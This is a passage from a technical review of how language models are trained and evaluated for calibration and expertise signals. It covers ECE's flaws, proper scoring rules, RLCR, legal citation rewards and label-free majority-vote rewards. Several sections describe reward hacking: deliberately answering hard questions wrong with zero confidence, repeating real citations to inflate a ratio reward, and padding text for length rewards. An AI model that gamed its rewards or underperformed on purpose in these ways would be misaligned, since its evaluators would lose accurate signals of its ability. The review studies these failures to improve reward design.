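ECE measures the same gaps as the reliability term but doesn't square them. It leaves out resolution, which is how far the forecasts separate rainy days from dry ones. Relabelling can't improve A's forecasts, but it easily repairs B's miscalibration. Anyone with B's record can read 80% as 90% and 10% as 4.3%, which brings B's ECE to 0 and Brier score to about 0.056.

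A developer who trains a model to lower its ECE can therefore succeed merely by moving every confidence towards the model's average accuracy. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) reports something close to this for temperature scaling, a standard correction that softens a model's probabilities. It reduced ECE by lowering confidence on all questions alike, but the scores remained poor at ranking right answers above wrong ones. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) points out that ECE may also fall simply because accuracy rises. If a model always gives 90% confidence and its accuracy goes from 60% to 80%, its ECE drops from 0.3 to 0.1.

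### Calibration without knowledge

Forecaster A needed to know how often it rains, but *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing this. The paper treats forecasting as a game in which an adversary chooses the weather. A forecaster who never randomises loses, because the adversary can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so that every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. If the forecaster instead picks at random between, say, 30% and 60%, and the adversary must choose the weather before seeing the draw, there is a way of randomising that makes the forecasts calibrated in the long run on any sequence of weather. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) notes that the adversary may see everything except the random draw, and that known strategies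 reduce the calibration error in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ forecasts.

An ignorant forecaster can pass a simpler test by using each new forecast to offset its past errors. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) considers a tester who only compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. The forecaster says 50% on the first day. After that, it says 100% whenever its forecasts so far add up to less than the number of rainy days, and 0% whenever they add up to more. The two totals always differ by exactly half a day, so after 100 days the average forecast is off by half a percentage point.

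That test is weak, but stronger tests have the same problem. *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) showed that, for any test that does not reject a forecaster who announces the true probabilities, it is possible to produce forecasts that pass on every sequence of outcomes. In Olszewski and Sandroni's version, if a true expert passes with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ whatever process generates the weather, an ignorant forecaster can pass with probability at least $1-\varepsilon-\delta$ on every sequence, for any $\delta$ above zero. For example, if a test fails true experts at most 5% of the time, an ignorant forecaster can pass it almost 95% of the time, however much data the tester collects.

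The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster, who wins by passing, and an adversary who chooses the sequence of outcomes. If the adversary had to reveal the probabilities it was using, the forecaster could repeat them and pass as a true expert would. By a minimax theorem, under certain technical conditions, a player who can randomise loses nothing by committing first. So the forecaster has a single random strategy that does almost as well against every possible sequence as it would if it knew the adversary's probabilities.

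The result needs three assumptions, and a tester can escape it by breaking any of them:

- *The test rarely fails a true expert, whatever the truth is.* A tester who rejected every Brier score above 0.1 would escape the theorem, but would also reject an expert who correctly said that each day's rain was a coin flip, since that expert scores 0.25. A milder option is to rule out some theories in advance. Olszewski and Sandroni (2006), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, found that a mild restriction can be enough to discredit false experts, even with limited data. Not every restriction works, though. Requiring all probabilities to lie between two limits doesn't help, while the proof no longer applies if the tester forbids a band of values in the middle.
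- *The test uses only the forecasts made so far and the outcomes so far.* A tester can instead demand a complete theory at the start, including forecasts for situations that may never arise, such as the chance of rain on Wednesday if Tuesday is wet. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, constructed a test of this kind that an ignorant forecaster cannot reliably pass.
- *The forecaster knows the test, or at least the odds with which the tester will choose among several.* No single strategy gives an ignorant forecaster a guaranteed chance of passing all the eligible tests at once.

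A language model answering a fixed set of questions usually gets no feedback between answers, so it can't correct its record as it goes. For most models, the more realistic worry is a constant forecast, where the model gives every answer the same confidence. The assumption that the forecaster knows the test still applies to language models, which is a theoretical reason to prefer a held-out diagnostic.

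### Truthful calibration measures

*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) calls a measure truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities cannot get a better score, on average, by reporting anything else. ECE fails this test badly, as an example from Hartline, Hu and Wu's *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows. Suppose the true probabilities of many events are scattered between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who always says 50% gets an ECE close to zero on a large sample. If ECE groups only identical forecasts, a forecaster who reports the true probabilities gets at least 1/3, because almost every forecast is alone in its group and differs from its outcome, which is 0 or 1, by at least 1/3.

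Wider bins avoid that extreme result but don't fix the underlying problem. Hartline and colleagues prove that replacing every forecast with the forecaster's average forecast never increases ECE, its binned variants or the other established measures they examined, whatever the data. If B forecast its average of 31% every day, its ECE would fall from 0.07 to 0.01, but its forecasts would lose all their information.

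Their alternative divides the forecasts into two bins at a random cut-off. In each bin, it sums the differences between forecasts and outcomes and squares the total. It then adds the two squares, averages the result over all cut-offs, and divides by the square of the number of forecasts. The measure's expected value equals the forecasts' error against the true probabilities plus a term that no choice of forecast can affect, so reporting the true probabilities is always optimal. Even so, on the 100 days above, A scores 0 and B scores about 0.0018. A truthful measure gives forecasters no reason to misreport, but any proper calibration measure must still give a vanishing error to every calibrated forecaster, including one who knows only the base rate.

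*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proves that when outcomes arrive one at a time, no measure that reliably separates calibrated from miscalibrated forecasts can be perfectly truthful. Its motivating example has three equal blocks of days: in the first, rain depends on a coin flip; in the second, every day is certain to be dry; and in the third, every day is certain to be rainy. Suppose each block has 100 days and it rains on 54 of the coin-flip days. An honest forecaster, who says 50% on each of those days, has an ECE of about 0.013 from bad luck alone. A strategic forecaster also says 50% on 8 of the dry days, so that it rains on 54 of the 108 days with a 50% forecast, and gets an ECE of exactly 0. The paper also constructs measures for which the gain from such strategies becomes tiny as the sequence grows, partly by adding a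 small squared-error (Brier) term.

### Why a proper scoring rule can be a target

A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it believes. For the Brier score, if the true probability is $p$ and the forecast is $c$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2=(c-p)^2+p(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $c=p$. The logarithmic score, which charges $-\log c$ if the event happens and $-\log(1-c)$ if it does not, is also proper. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 90% and says 30% to match the base rate, its expected Brier penalty rises by 0.36, and nothing it says on other days can win that back. This is the price of lost resolution, which ECE doesn't charge.

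Reinforcement learning also needs a score for each individual answer. For a single answer, ECE is the absolute difference between confidence and outcome. If the model states confidence $c$ and is correct with probability $p$, the expected difference is $p(1-c)+(1-p)c$. This is linear in $c$, so the best policy is to claim 100% confidence whenever $p$ is above one half and 0% whenever it is below.

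A weather forecaster can't change how often it rains, so the uncertainty term in the Brier score is fixed. But a language model produces the answers whose correctness it forecasts, so it can bring that term to zero by answering every question wrongly. If it also states 0% confidence in each answer, it gets a perfect Brier score.

### Rewarding correctness and calibration together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, deal with this by adding a reward for being right. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses

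$$R=z-(c-z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model says so, its expected reward is $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model gains by giving the answer most likely to be right and by being honest about its chances. The logarithmic score doesn't combine with correctness in the same way. An even chance of being right would then earn about −0.19, which is worse than a deliberately wrong answer with near-zero confidence.

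Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so some questions were much harder than others. The model reasoned, answered, analyzed its uncertainty in writing and then stated its confidence as a number. For comparison, they also trained the same model on correctness alone.

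| Test questions | Reward | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Six other datasets | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Six other datasets | Correctness and Brier | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The fall in ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 is weak evidence that the model learned which of its answers were wrong. A model with 62.1% accuracy that always gave 62.1% confidence would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of about 0.235. Most of the improvement in the Brier score on HotpotQA was therefore possible without distinguishing between questions. The rise in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69 is better evidence of a moderate gain in discrimination, because a constant confidence always gives 0.50. The same experiment also produced high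 discrimination with poor calibration. When Damani and colleagues took confidence from the probabilities the correctness-only model gave to the words of its answer, AUROC was 0.72, the best of all their methods, but ECE was 0.36.

The reward seems to matter more than the written analysis. Asking the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis.

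Later experiments also show a mixture of real improvement and predictions moving towards the average success rate. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) used four variants of a Brier reward to train a 7-billion-parameter agent to state, at every step, how likely it was to complete its task. The agent worked in ALFWorld, a text-based world of household tasks. ECE fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, and the Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, so an agent that always said 5.7% would have had a Brier score of 0.054. Hathidara acknowledges that much of the drop came from learning this base rate. But AUROC in the first three steps also rose, from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, which learning the base rate alone can't explain. The agent had become better at recognising which tasks it would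 fail, but in ALFWorld it was no better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why discrimination improves so slowly. Before training, the three models they examined stated confidence below 50% less than 5% of the time. Reinforcement learning only adjusts what a model produces, so a model that rarely says 20% has little chance to learn when 20% would be right. When they trained Qwen3-8B with the RLCR reward, ECE fell during training but AUROC did not rise. The finished model still averaged an AUROC of 0.82 across eight mathematics benchmarks, against 0.73 for a model trained on correctness alone, so the flat AUROC curve during training probably understates what it learned.

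Their remedy is supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning, on examples spread evenly over the range of confidence values. Each example's target is the average of the model's success rate on that question and the correctness of that particular answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Fine-tuning followed by RLCR lowered ECE on the mathematics benchmarks from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised AUROC to 0.86. On general reasoning questions, fine-tuning alone cut ECE from 0.47 to 0.25 but also lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61, a loss that ECE alone would not have shown.

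Training does not always reach the theoretical optimum, where calibration does not reduce accuracy. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) repeated RLCR on several models. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters reached 52.1% accuracy on mathematics with RLCR, and 59.5% when rewarded for correctness alone. The paper's own method also has the model rate its confidence in its reasoning, and penalises high ratings when the answer is wrong. This recovered about 4.6 of the 7.4 points lost. On unfamiliar kinds of question, the three models tested with this method still had an ECE between 0.16 and 0.19, so overconfidence remained.

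### Giving up on hard questions

Even with a proper scoring rule, a model may get more reward by failing some questions on purpose. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. If a model answers correctly with probability $p$ and reports $p$ as its confidence, its expected reward is $p-kp(1-p)$, where $k$ is the weight on the Brier term. For $k$ up to 1, this never falls as $p$ rises, so failing on purpose gains nothing. For $k=2$, it is negative when $p$ is between 0 and one half, so on questions the model would probably get wrong, it gets a higher expected reward by deliberately answering incorrectly and stating 0% confidence.

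Tan and colleagues tested this on a model with 3 billion parameters. With a Brier reward and no reward for correctness, accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets. With $k=2$ the result depended on the data. Accuracy was almost unchanged on one mathematics dataset and collapsed to zero on another. On the modified HotpotQA questions the model became selective:

| HotpotQA questions | Correctness only | Brier weight 1 | Brier weight 2 |
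| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% |
| Medium | 42.5% | 41.8% | 23.2% |
| Hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% |

With a weight of 2, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. Some of its responses were "Unknown", with a confidence of 0. These answers are perfectly calibrated, so they would make the model look better in a report that gave only the calibration error.

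A weight of 1 removes the incentive to fail but leaves little incentive to improve on hard questions. The expected reward is $p^2$, so raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds 0.03, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. A reward for correctness alone adds 0.10 in both cases. In Tan and colleagues' results, the resulting loss of accuracy seems small for the Brier reward, at about two percentage points on the hard questions of the mathematics dataset where the collapse had occurred. But a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores, which also met all their conditions, cut accuracy on those questions from 41.9% to 29.2%.

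## Citations, legal vocabulary and length as signs of expertise

Unlike calibration error, the number of citations, technical terms or words in an answer can be measured without checking whether the answer is right, yet readers often treat these features as signs of expertise. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed users' votes between answers from models with web search. Irrelevant citations were associated with a higher chance of winning almost as strongly as supporting citations were (regression coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). However, voters in *SciArena* (2025), which compares answers to scientific questions, marked answers down for irrelevant citations, and human judges in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) preferred fewer citations, drawn from more varied sources. Training on human votes might therefore reward the number of citations in some settings and not in others. Sahoo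 and Shenk (2026) rewarded the number of citations directly in *Better Call Reward*.

### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to raise the reward

$$r(y)=1.0\,\tilde c(y)+0.7\,\tilde l(y)+0.3\,\tilde w(y),$$

where $c$, $l$ and $w$ are the numbers of citations, legal terms and words in the answer $y$. The tilde means that they measured each count in standard deviations from the untrained model's average and limited the result to between −3 and 3. The untrained model averaged 108 words in the sample they used for this, with a standard deviation of about 67. Nothing in the reward depends on whether the answer is correct, or on whether the model gives one.

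The questions came from 16 yes-or-no tasks in LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests. They covered subjects such as hearsay, jurisdiction and contract clauses. Sahoo and Shenk prompted the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No" and limited responses to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained on 476 questions and tested on 320 others, 20 from each task.

| | Before training | After training |
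| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.500 | 0.072 |
| Share of properly formatted answers | 0.900 | 0.109 |
| Accuracy among those answers | 0.556 | 0.657 |
| Citations per response | 0.056 | 0.609 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.094 | 1.075 |
| Words per response | 107.1 | 193.4 |

Accuracy fell on every task, and on nine of them it fell to zero. By step 45 of 476, accuracy on a separate set of 84 questions was already down to 0.333, with no sign of the initial gain that overoptimisation curves often show. This was a single training run, but chance can't plausibly explain a drop of this size.

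### Missing answers

The entire drop in accuracy, from 0.500 to 0.072, came from missing answers, which are counted as wrong. Before training, the model answered 90% of the questions and got 55.6% of those right. Afterwards, it answered 10.9% and got 65.7% of those right.

There is little evidence that the trained model could still reason about law and had only stopped stating its conclusions. The 65.7% figure comes from about 35 answers, with a 95% interval from 49% to 79%, and on the set of 84 questions the trained model answered only five and got one right. The untrained model scored no better than a coin flip, so there was also little ability to preserve. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, measured 0.873 for the same untrained model on LegalBench's causality task, where Sahoo and Shenk measured 0.30. Sahoo and Shenk had switched off the model's reasoning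 mode and used only 20 questions per task, which may explain some of the gap.

The answers may have disappeared because the model learned to avoid committing itself, or because it ran out of room. The average response grew from 136 tokens at step 5 to 250 over the second half of training. The length term keeps rising until a response reaches about 308 words, but the 256-token limit allows only about 193. Because the prompt asked for the answer at the very end, a response that runs into the limit is cut off before giving it.

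Truncation alone can do this much damage. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning run on a number puzzle in which a 256-token limit cut off every response, so none could earn a proper score. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only about 3% were cut off, and the model nearly solved the task. Truncation seems the simpler explanation for Sahoo and Shenk's result too, because responses averaged 250 tokens and few of them probably ended before the limit. But a model that had learned to avoid answering could also write until it reached the limit. Sahoo and Shenk called the collapse "strategic" in an earlier abstract, but their full paper doesn't decide between the two explanations. They suggest testing the trained model again with a higher limit, which should show which one is right.

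### Is it optimal never to answer?

Sahoo and Shenk also offer a proof that never answering is the best response to any reward of this kind, assuming that the three counts don't depend on whether the model answers. According to their proposition, a model that never answers gets at least as much reward as any model with the same expected counts, and strictly more than one that sometimes gives short answers.

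Under the assumption, the first part establishes only a tie. The reward depends only on the counts, so two models whose counts follow the same distribution earn the same reward. Equal averages aren't quite enough, because of the limits at −3 and 3. A model that always answers would be just as optimal as one that answers 90% of the time, so the reward wouldn't push training away from the latter.

The second part holds only if responses with an answer are shorter, which contradicts the assumption. The proof compares the trained model's 193-word responses with a one-word answer. But before training, nine in ten responses contained an answer and the average length was 107 words, so responses with answers weren't usually short.

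Without a token limit, the reward slightly favours answering. Adding "Answer: Yes" to a text of fewer than 300 words adds two words and raises the reward by about 0.009. With the limit, a model that gives its answer and stops at 150 words writes about 43 fewer words than it could, which lowers the reward by about 0.19. The reward therefore favours continuing to write, and the answer is lost because it comes last. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that the limit breaks their assumption, but they think this strengthens the result. It seems better to read the proposition as a claim about this particular set-up, since a different prompt could remove the conflict.

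They propose two such changes: asking for the answer first, and capping the length reward at what fits within the limit. They also suggest penalising responses without an answer. A control run in *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) gives some idea of what a format reward can do. Rewarding format alone brought the share of responses with an answer line to 99%, so the model gave usable answers more often. Average accuracy over eight sampled responses rose from 42.5% to 60.3%, but accuracy when the model always chose its most likely next token fell from 67.3% to 63.7%.

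### The Confidence Theater Score

Sahoo and Shenk had built a diagnostic to catch this kind of failure. The Confidence Theater Score (CTS) rates how lawyerly a response looks, whether or not it is correct. With their baseline averages filled in, it is

$$\mathrm{CTS}=\sigma\!\left(\frac{0.40\,(c-0.25)+0.35\,(l-0.29)+0.25\,(w-10.8)}{10.8}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weights make citations look like the most important input, but responses contain about one citation at most and often more than a hundred words. An extra citation moves the score only as much as 1.6 extra words. A response with average numbers of citations and legal terms scores about 0.90 at 107 words and 0.985 at 193.

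As accuracy fell from 0.500 to 0.072, the average CTS rose from 0.836 to 0.982. In one example, the untrained model correctly replied "Answer: Yes" and scored 0.445. The trained model wrote 203 words about a contract's severability clause, with no citations, no legal terms and no answer, and scored 0.988.

The CTS failed because it used the same three counts as the reward. Training raised those counts, especially the word count, and the CTS rose with them. A high CTS could warn that responses had become longer, but a correct 193-word response would have scored the same. Once nearly every response scored close to 0.99, the CTS could not separate good responses from bad. The share of properly formatted answers, which isn't part of the reward, made the problem visible immediately.

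Even before training, responses with a higher CTS were slightly less likely to be correct. The experiment therefore shows what happens when training optimizes for a poor signal, but provides little evidence about how a good signal loses its value.

### Checking the form of a citation

A second diagnostic in the same paper, the Citation Plausibility Rate, checks whether a citation has a plausible form. A full citation must name a known series of published decisions or statutes, with a volume from 1 to 600, a year from 1789 to 2025 and a page number no higher than 9,999. A bare case name passes if each party's name has at least three letters, so an invented "Smith v. Nobody" would pass. Sahoo and Shenk found 12 case names in the trained model's responses to the 84 questions, and all 12 passed.

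But the average rate was only 0.107, because responses without any citation scored 0. The earlier abstract reported that 89.3% of the citations were implausible, a figure that is just 1 minus this average. The full paper corrects this and warns against reading the average as a rate of invented citations.

A strange-looking name does not prove that the model invented a case either. The extraction program kept one capitalised word per party, so *United States v. Scott* became "States v. Scott". The most frequent string, "Boxx v. Long", appeared five times. Sahoo and Shenk took it for a memorised pattern, but it is probably a real case with its name cut short. An opinion by the US appeals judge Tashima (2001) concerns Michael Boxx and Heather Long Warrior, who was injured when his truck rolled over on the Crow Reservation. The model may still have cited the case for something it did not decide.

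### Rewarding citations that a database can find

Sahoo and Shenk recommend counting only citations that a case-law database confirms. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* searches about 18 million citations and reports whether each one is found, not found or ambiguous. It doesn't cover statutes and can't check a case name without a volume and page number.

In a student project at Stanford, Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, trained a model on this kind of signal, for medical rather than legal references. A program looked up each reference in two scholarly indexes, and the reward was

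$$R=\frac{V-2F}{V+F}-0.1\,u,$$

where $V$ is the number of references it confirmed, $F$ is the number it did not, and $u$ is the share of sentences without a citation. A response with no references earned −1. Goyal trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,479 questions about COVID-19 and tested it with four responses to each of 40 other medical questions.

The share of references that failed the lookup fell from 85.5% to 76.7%. Confirmed references rose from 168 to 287, while the total number of references per response barely changed, from 7.2 to 7.7. Goyal chose the best checkpoint using the same 40 questions, so 76.7% is probably slightly too low. The last checkpoint, at 79.7%, was still clearly better than the untrained model.

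Some of the gain may have come from leaving out DOIs, the permanent identifiers for publications. The program rejected a reference if its DOI led to a different title, so a reference to a real paper would fail with an invented DOI but could pass with none. The share of references with a DOI fell from 54% to 14%. Readers are better off without false identifiers, but dropping them doesn't mean that the model recalls more real papers.

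The reward also had a loophole. If a share $v$ of the references is real, the first term equals $3v-2$. A response with no references gets −1, so citing nothing scores higher when less than a third of the references are real. The best checkpoint averaged −1.31, so it would have scored higher by giving no references. The model didn't learn to do this, perhaps because it almost never left out references to begin with and so had few chances to learn that omitting them raised the reward.

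A legal model trained by Hu and colleagues exploited a similar reward, the share of its statute citations that matched a database of real statutes. If one of three citations is real, repeating it nine more times raises that share from 33% to 83%. The model did much the same. Its citations per response rose from 3.2 to 12.5 and its reward from 0.542 to 0.934, while its score for applying the right statutes barely changed, from 0.667 to 0.669. When they instead removed the reward from training once it stopped helping on a separate development set, the reward reached only 0.761, but the score for applying the right statutes rose to 0.681. Goyal's reward is also a ratio, but an audit found that duplicates stayed near 10% of references, so repetition doesn't explain the improvement in that study.

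A failed lookup doesn't prove that a source is fake. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared automatic lookups in five databases with human labels and found that the two agreed on only 46% of a sample, partly because the lookups could not distinguish invented works from real ones missing from the databases. Training on such a signal rewards a model for citing well-indexed sources. Goyal's model did shift towards famous papers. When asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, it cited a study on exactly that before training, but afterwards it cited better-known work on anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia.

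A successful lookup doesn't show that the source supports the claim. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) sorted the citation errors in court filings into five kinds. A lookup can catch cases that don't exist and names that don't match the citation. Catching wrong page numbers, altered quotations and real cases that don't support the stated point requires reading the case. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-5 check citations using search tools, it caught 83% of the misrepresented cases but 53% of the wrong page numbers.

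## Confidence and agreement as rewards

Label-free reinforcement learning rewards a language model for being confident in its answers, or for giving the same answer repeatedly, so it needs no answer key. Unlike a citation lookup, it does not compare the model's output with anything outside the model. Confidence and agreement do carry information about correctness in a model that has not yet trained on them.

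### Why the signals work before training

If a model attempts the same mathematics problem many times, with some randomness in its choice of words, its answers usually differ. Correct solutions all reach the same number, while mistakes can lead to many different ones. A model that is right 30% of the time and spreads its errors over dozens of numbers will therefore still give the correct answer more often than any other.

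*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) measured the benefit of majority voting on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics. With two answers per problem, the majority answer was right 33% of the time. Voting between two answers is no more accurate than taking a single answer if ties are broken at random. With 32 answers, accuracy rose to 49%, and with 1,024 it reached 51%.

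Majority voting stops helping when a model's wrong answers tend to be the same. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when a question has only two possible answers, the majority in a large sample is right only if the model is right more than half of the time. On an open question, a common wrong answer can also win the vote. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, majority-vote accuracy peaked at 38.4% with 32 answers and fell to 37.3% with 1,024, perhaps because larger votes selected common wrong answers more reliably.

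Confidence is a less direct clue to correctness. At each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and on a familiar problem it tends to concentrate that probability on a few of them. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) give two conditions for training on confidence. The model must already assign a useful share of its probability to good solutions, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the questions used in training.

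### From diagnostic to reward

Let $\pi_t(v)$ be the probability that the model gives token $v$ at step $t$, and let $V$ be the number of tokens in its vocabulary. The *token entropy*

$$H_t=-\sum_v \pi_t(v)\log\pi_t(v)$$

is 0 when one token has all the probability and about 0.69 when two tokens share it equally. A reward for low entropy is minus the average of $H_t$ over the response. *Self-certainty* measures how far the probabilities are from a uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token the same chance:

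$$S_t=\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,\pi_t)=-\log V-\frac{1}{V}\sum_v\log\pi_t(v).$$

The reward is again the average over the response.

For the *majority-vote reward*, the model answers the question $N$ times. If $a_i$ is the final answer of response $i$,

$$r_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_i=\hat a\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad \hat a=\text{the most frequent of } a_1,\dots,a_N.$$

Test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a model on the test questions themselves and rewards responses that agree with the majority answer. Researchers often combine it with the GRPO algorithm, which subtracts the average reward for all responses to a question from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. Training then makes responses that agree with the majority more likely and the others less likely.

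### When the majority is wrong

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, and gives various other wrong answers the remaining 10%. A vote over many samples will pick the wrong answer. He et al. analyze what happens if each round of training finds the best balance between the reward and a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, with the model at the start of the round as the reference. Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, while the other answers keep their relative shares. If that factor is 2, the odds of the wrong answer rise from 1:1 to 2:1 after one round and 4:1 after two.

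| Rounds | Share of the majority answer | Accuracy if the majority is wrong | Accuracy if the majority is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 26.7% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 8.9% | 88.9% |
| 5 | 97.0% | 2.4% | 97.0% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The last column reverses the shares, so the model starts out giving the right answer 50% of the time and the common wrong answer 40%. Training on the same reward now makes it right almost always. Since the average reward equals the share of the majority answer, a developer who watched only the reward would see identical curves in both cases.

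This calculation assumes that the most common answer never changes. It didn't change when He and colleagues trained on four problems separately, with 1,024 answers per step. Its share of the answers rose from between 7% and 15% at the start to more than 98% after 50 steps.

With small groups, luck matters. In the example, the correct answer would win about 38% of votes among eight answers, so a few lucky votes early on could put it in the lead. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, studied this race between the two most common answers. If each answer has its own adjustable score, the probability that the runner-up wins is approximately

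$$P\!\left(Z>\frac{\zeta}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right),$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable, $\zeta$ is the initial gap between the two scores (here $\log(0.5/0.4)\approx0.22$), $\eta$ is the step size and $\bar\sigma$ reflects the noise of the votes. In one simulation with groups of eight, the runner-up won 30% of the time. Smaller steps average out the noise and make the initial leader more certain to win, which is no help if it is wrong.

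In a real network the answers share parameters, so changes to the less common answers also shift the gap between the two leaders. The initial leader can therefore lose even without noise. Hwang and colleagues took this into account when they predicted, before training, which answer the network would settle on for each multiple-choice question. Their predictions beat a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. The outcome also seems hard to reverse. When they continued training on 1,792 questions after one answer had reached 95%, no other answer overtook it.

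### Five rewards on the same model

In their main experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They compared five label-free rewards, tuning the settings separately for each. They then tested the trained models on problems from three competitions, with the models generating 32 solutions per problem.

At first, training on majority votes matched or beat training on the correct answers. Then accuracy on the competition problems fell while the reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. The other rewards also brought early gains but failed in different ways. In the table, $y_t$ is the token the model chose at step $t$ and $n$ is the number of tokens in the response.

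| Reward | Formula | Failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 1 if the answer matches the majority, otherwise 0 | Slow degradation |
| Self-certainty | $\frac1n\sum_t S_t$ | Slow degradation |
| Token-level entropy | $-\frac1n\sum_t H_t$ | Repetition |
| Trajectory-level entropy | $\frac1n\sum_t\log\pi_t(y_t)$ | Repetition |
| Probability | $\prod_t\pi_t(y_t)$ | Overly brief answers |

The probability reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a response, so almost every extra token lowers it. A response of 10 tokens with a probability of 90% each scores 0.35, about the same as 100 tokens at 99% each. A model can therefore get a higher reward by leaving out its reasoning than by assigning it a higher probability.

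The two entropy rewards use averages, so a model can increase its reward by adding predictable text. Suppose a solution has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5. If the model then repeats a phrase for another 300 tokens at an entropy of 0.02, the average falls to 0.14 although the solution hasn't changed. Yang et al. write both rewards as sums. Extra tokens can never raise a sum-based reward, so it would favour short answers. He et al. suggest averaging the log-probabilities to correct the probability reward's bias towards short answers, but that average is their trajectory-level reward, which failed because it led to repetition.

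Self-certainty is also an average, but it puts less pressure on the model to settle on one token. It gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so it depends heavily on how little probability the model assigns to the unlikely ones. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give a self-certainty of 2.08. Probabilities of 49.99% for two tokens and 0.01% for each of the others give 3.57, even though the entropy is four times as high. This weaker pressure to settle on one token may be why the reward did less damage and also brought smaller gains.

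The majority vote depends only on the final answer, so neither padding nor brevity helps by itself. A model can raise this reward only by making its answers agree. This is harmless where the majority is right, so the damage builds up through the questions where it is wrong. Taking more answers per question made the model collapse sooner, within 180 steps with 32 answers and within 220 with 16. With eight or fewer, it remained stable for the whole pass through the data. A correct minority is less likely to win a larger vote by chance. In the example above, its chance of winning falls from 38% with eight answers to about 27% with 32.

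He and colleagues call the eventual collapse inevitable, which is somewhat stronger than their evidence supports. Self-certainty with a KL penalty did not collapse in their runs, and neither did majority-vote training of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model already fine-tuned on worked reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter Llama base model failed by step 40. The stable models might also have collapsed in a longer run, but training clearly stays stable much longer from some starting points than from others.

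### Effects between questions

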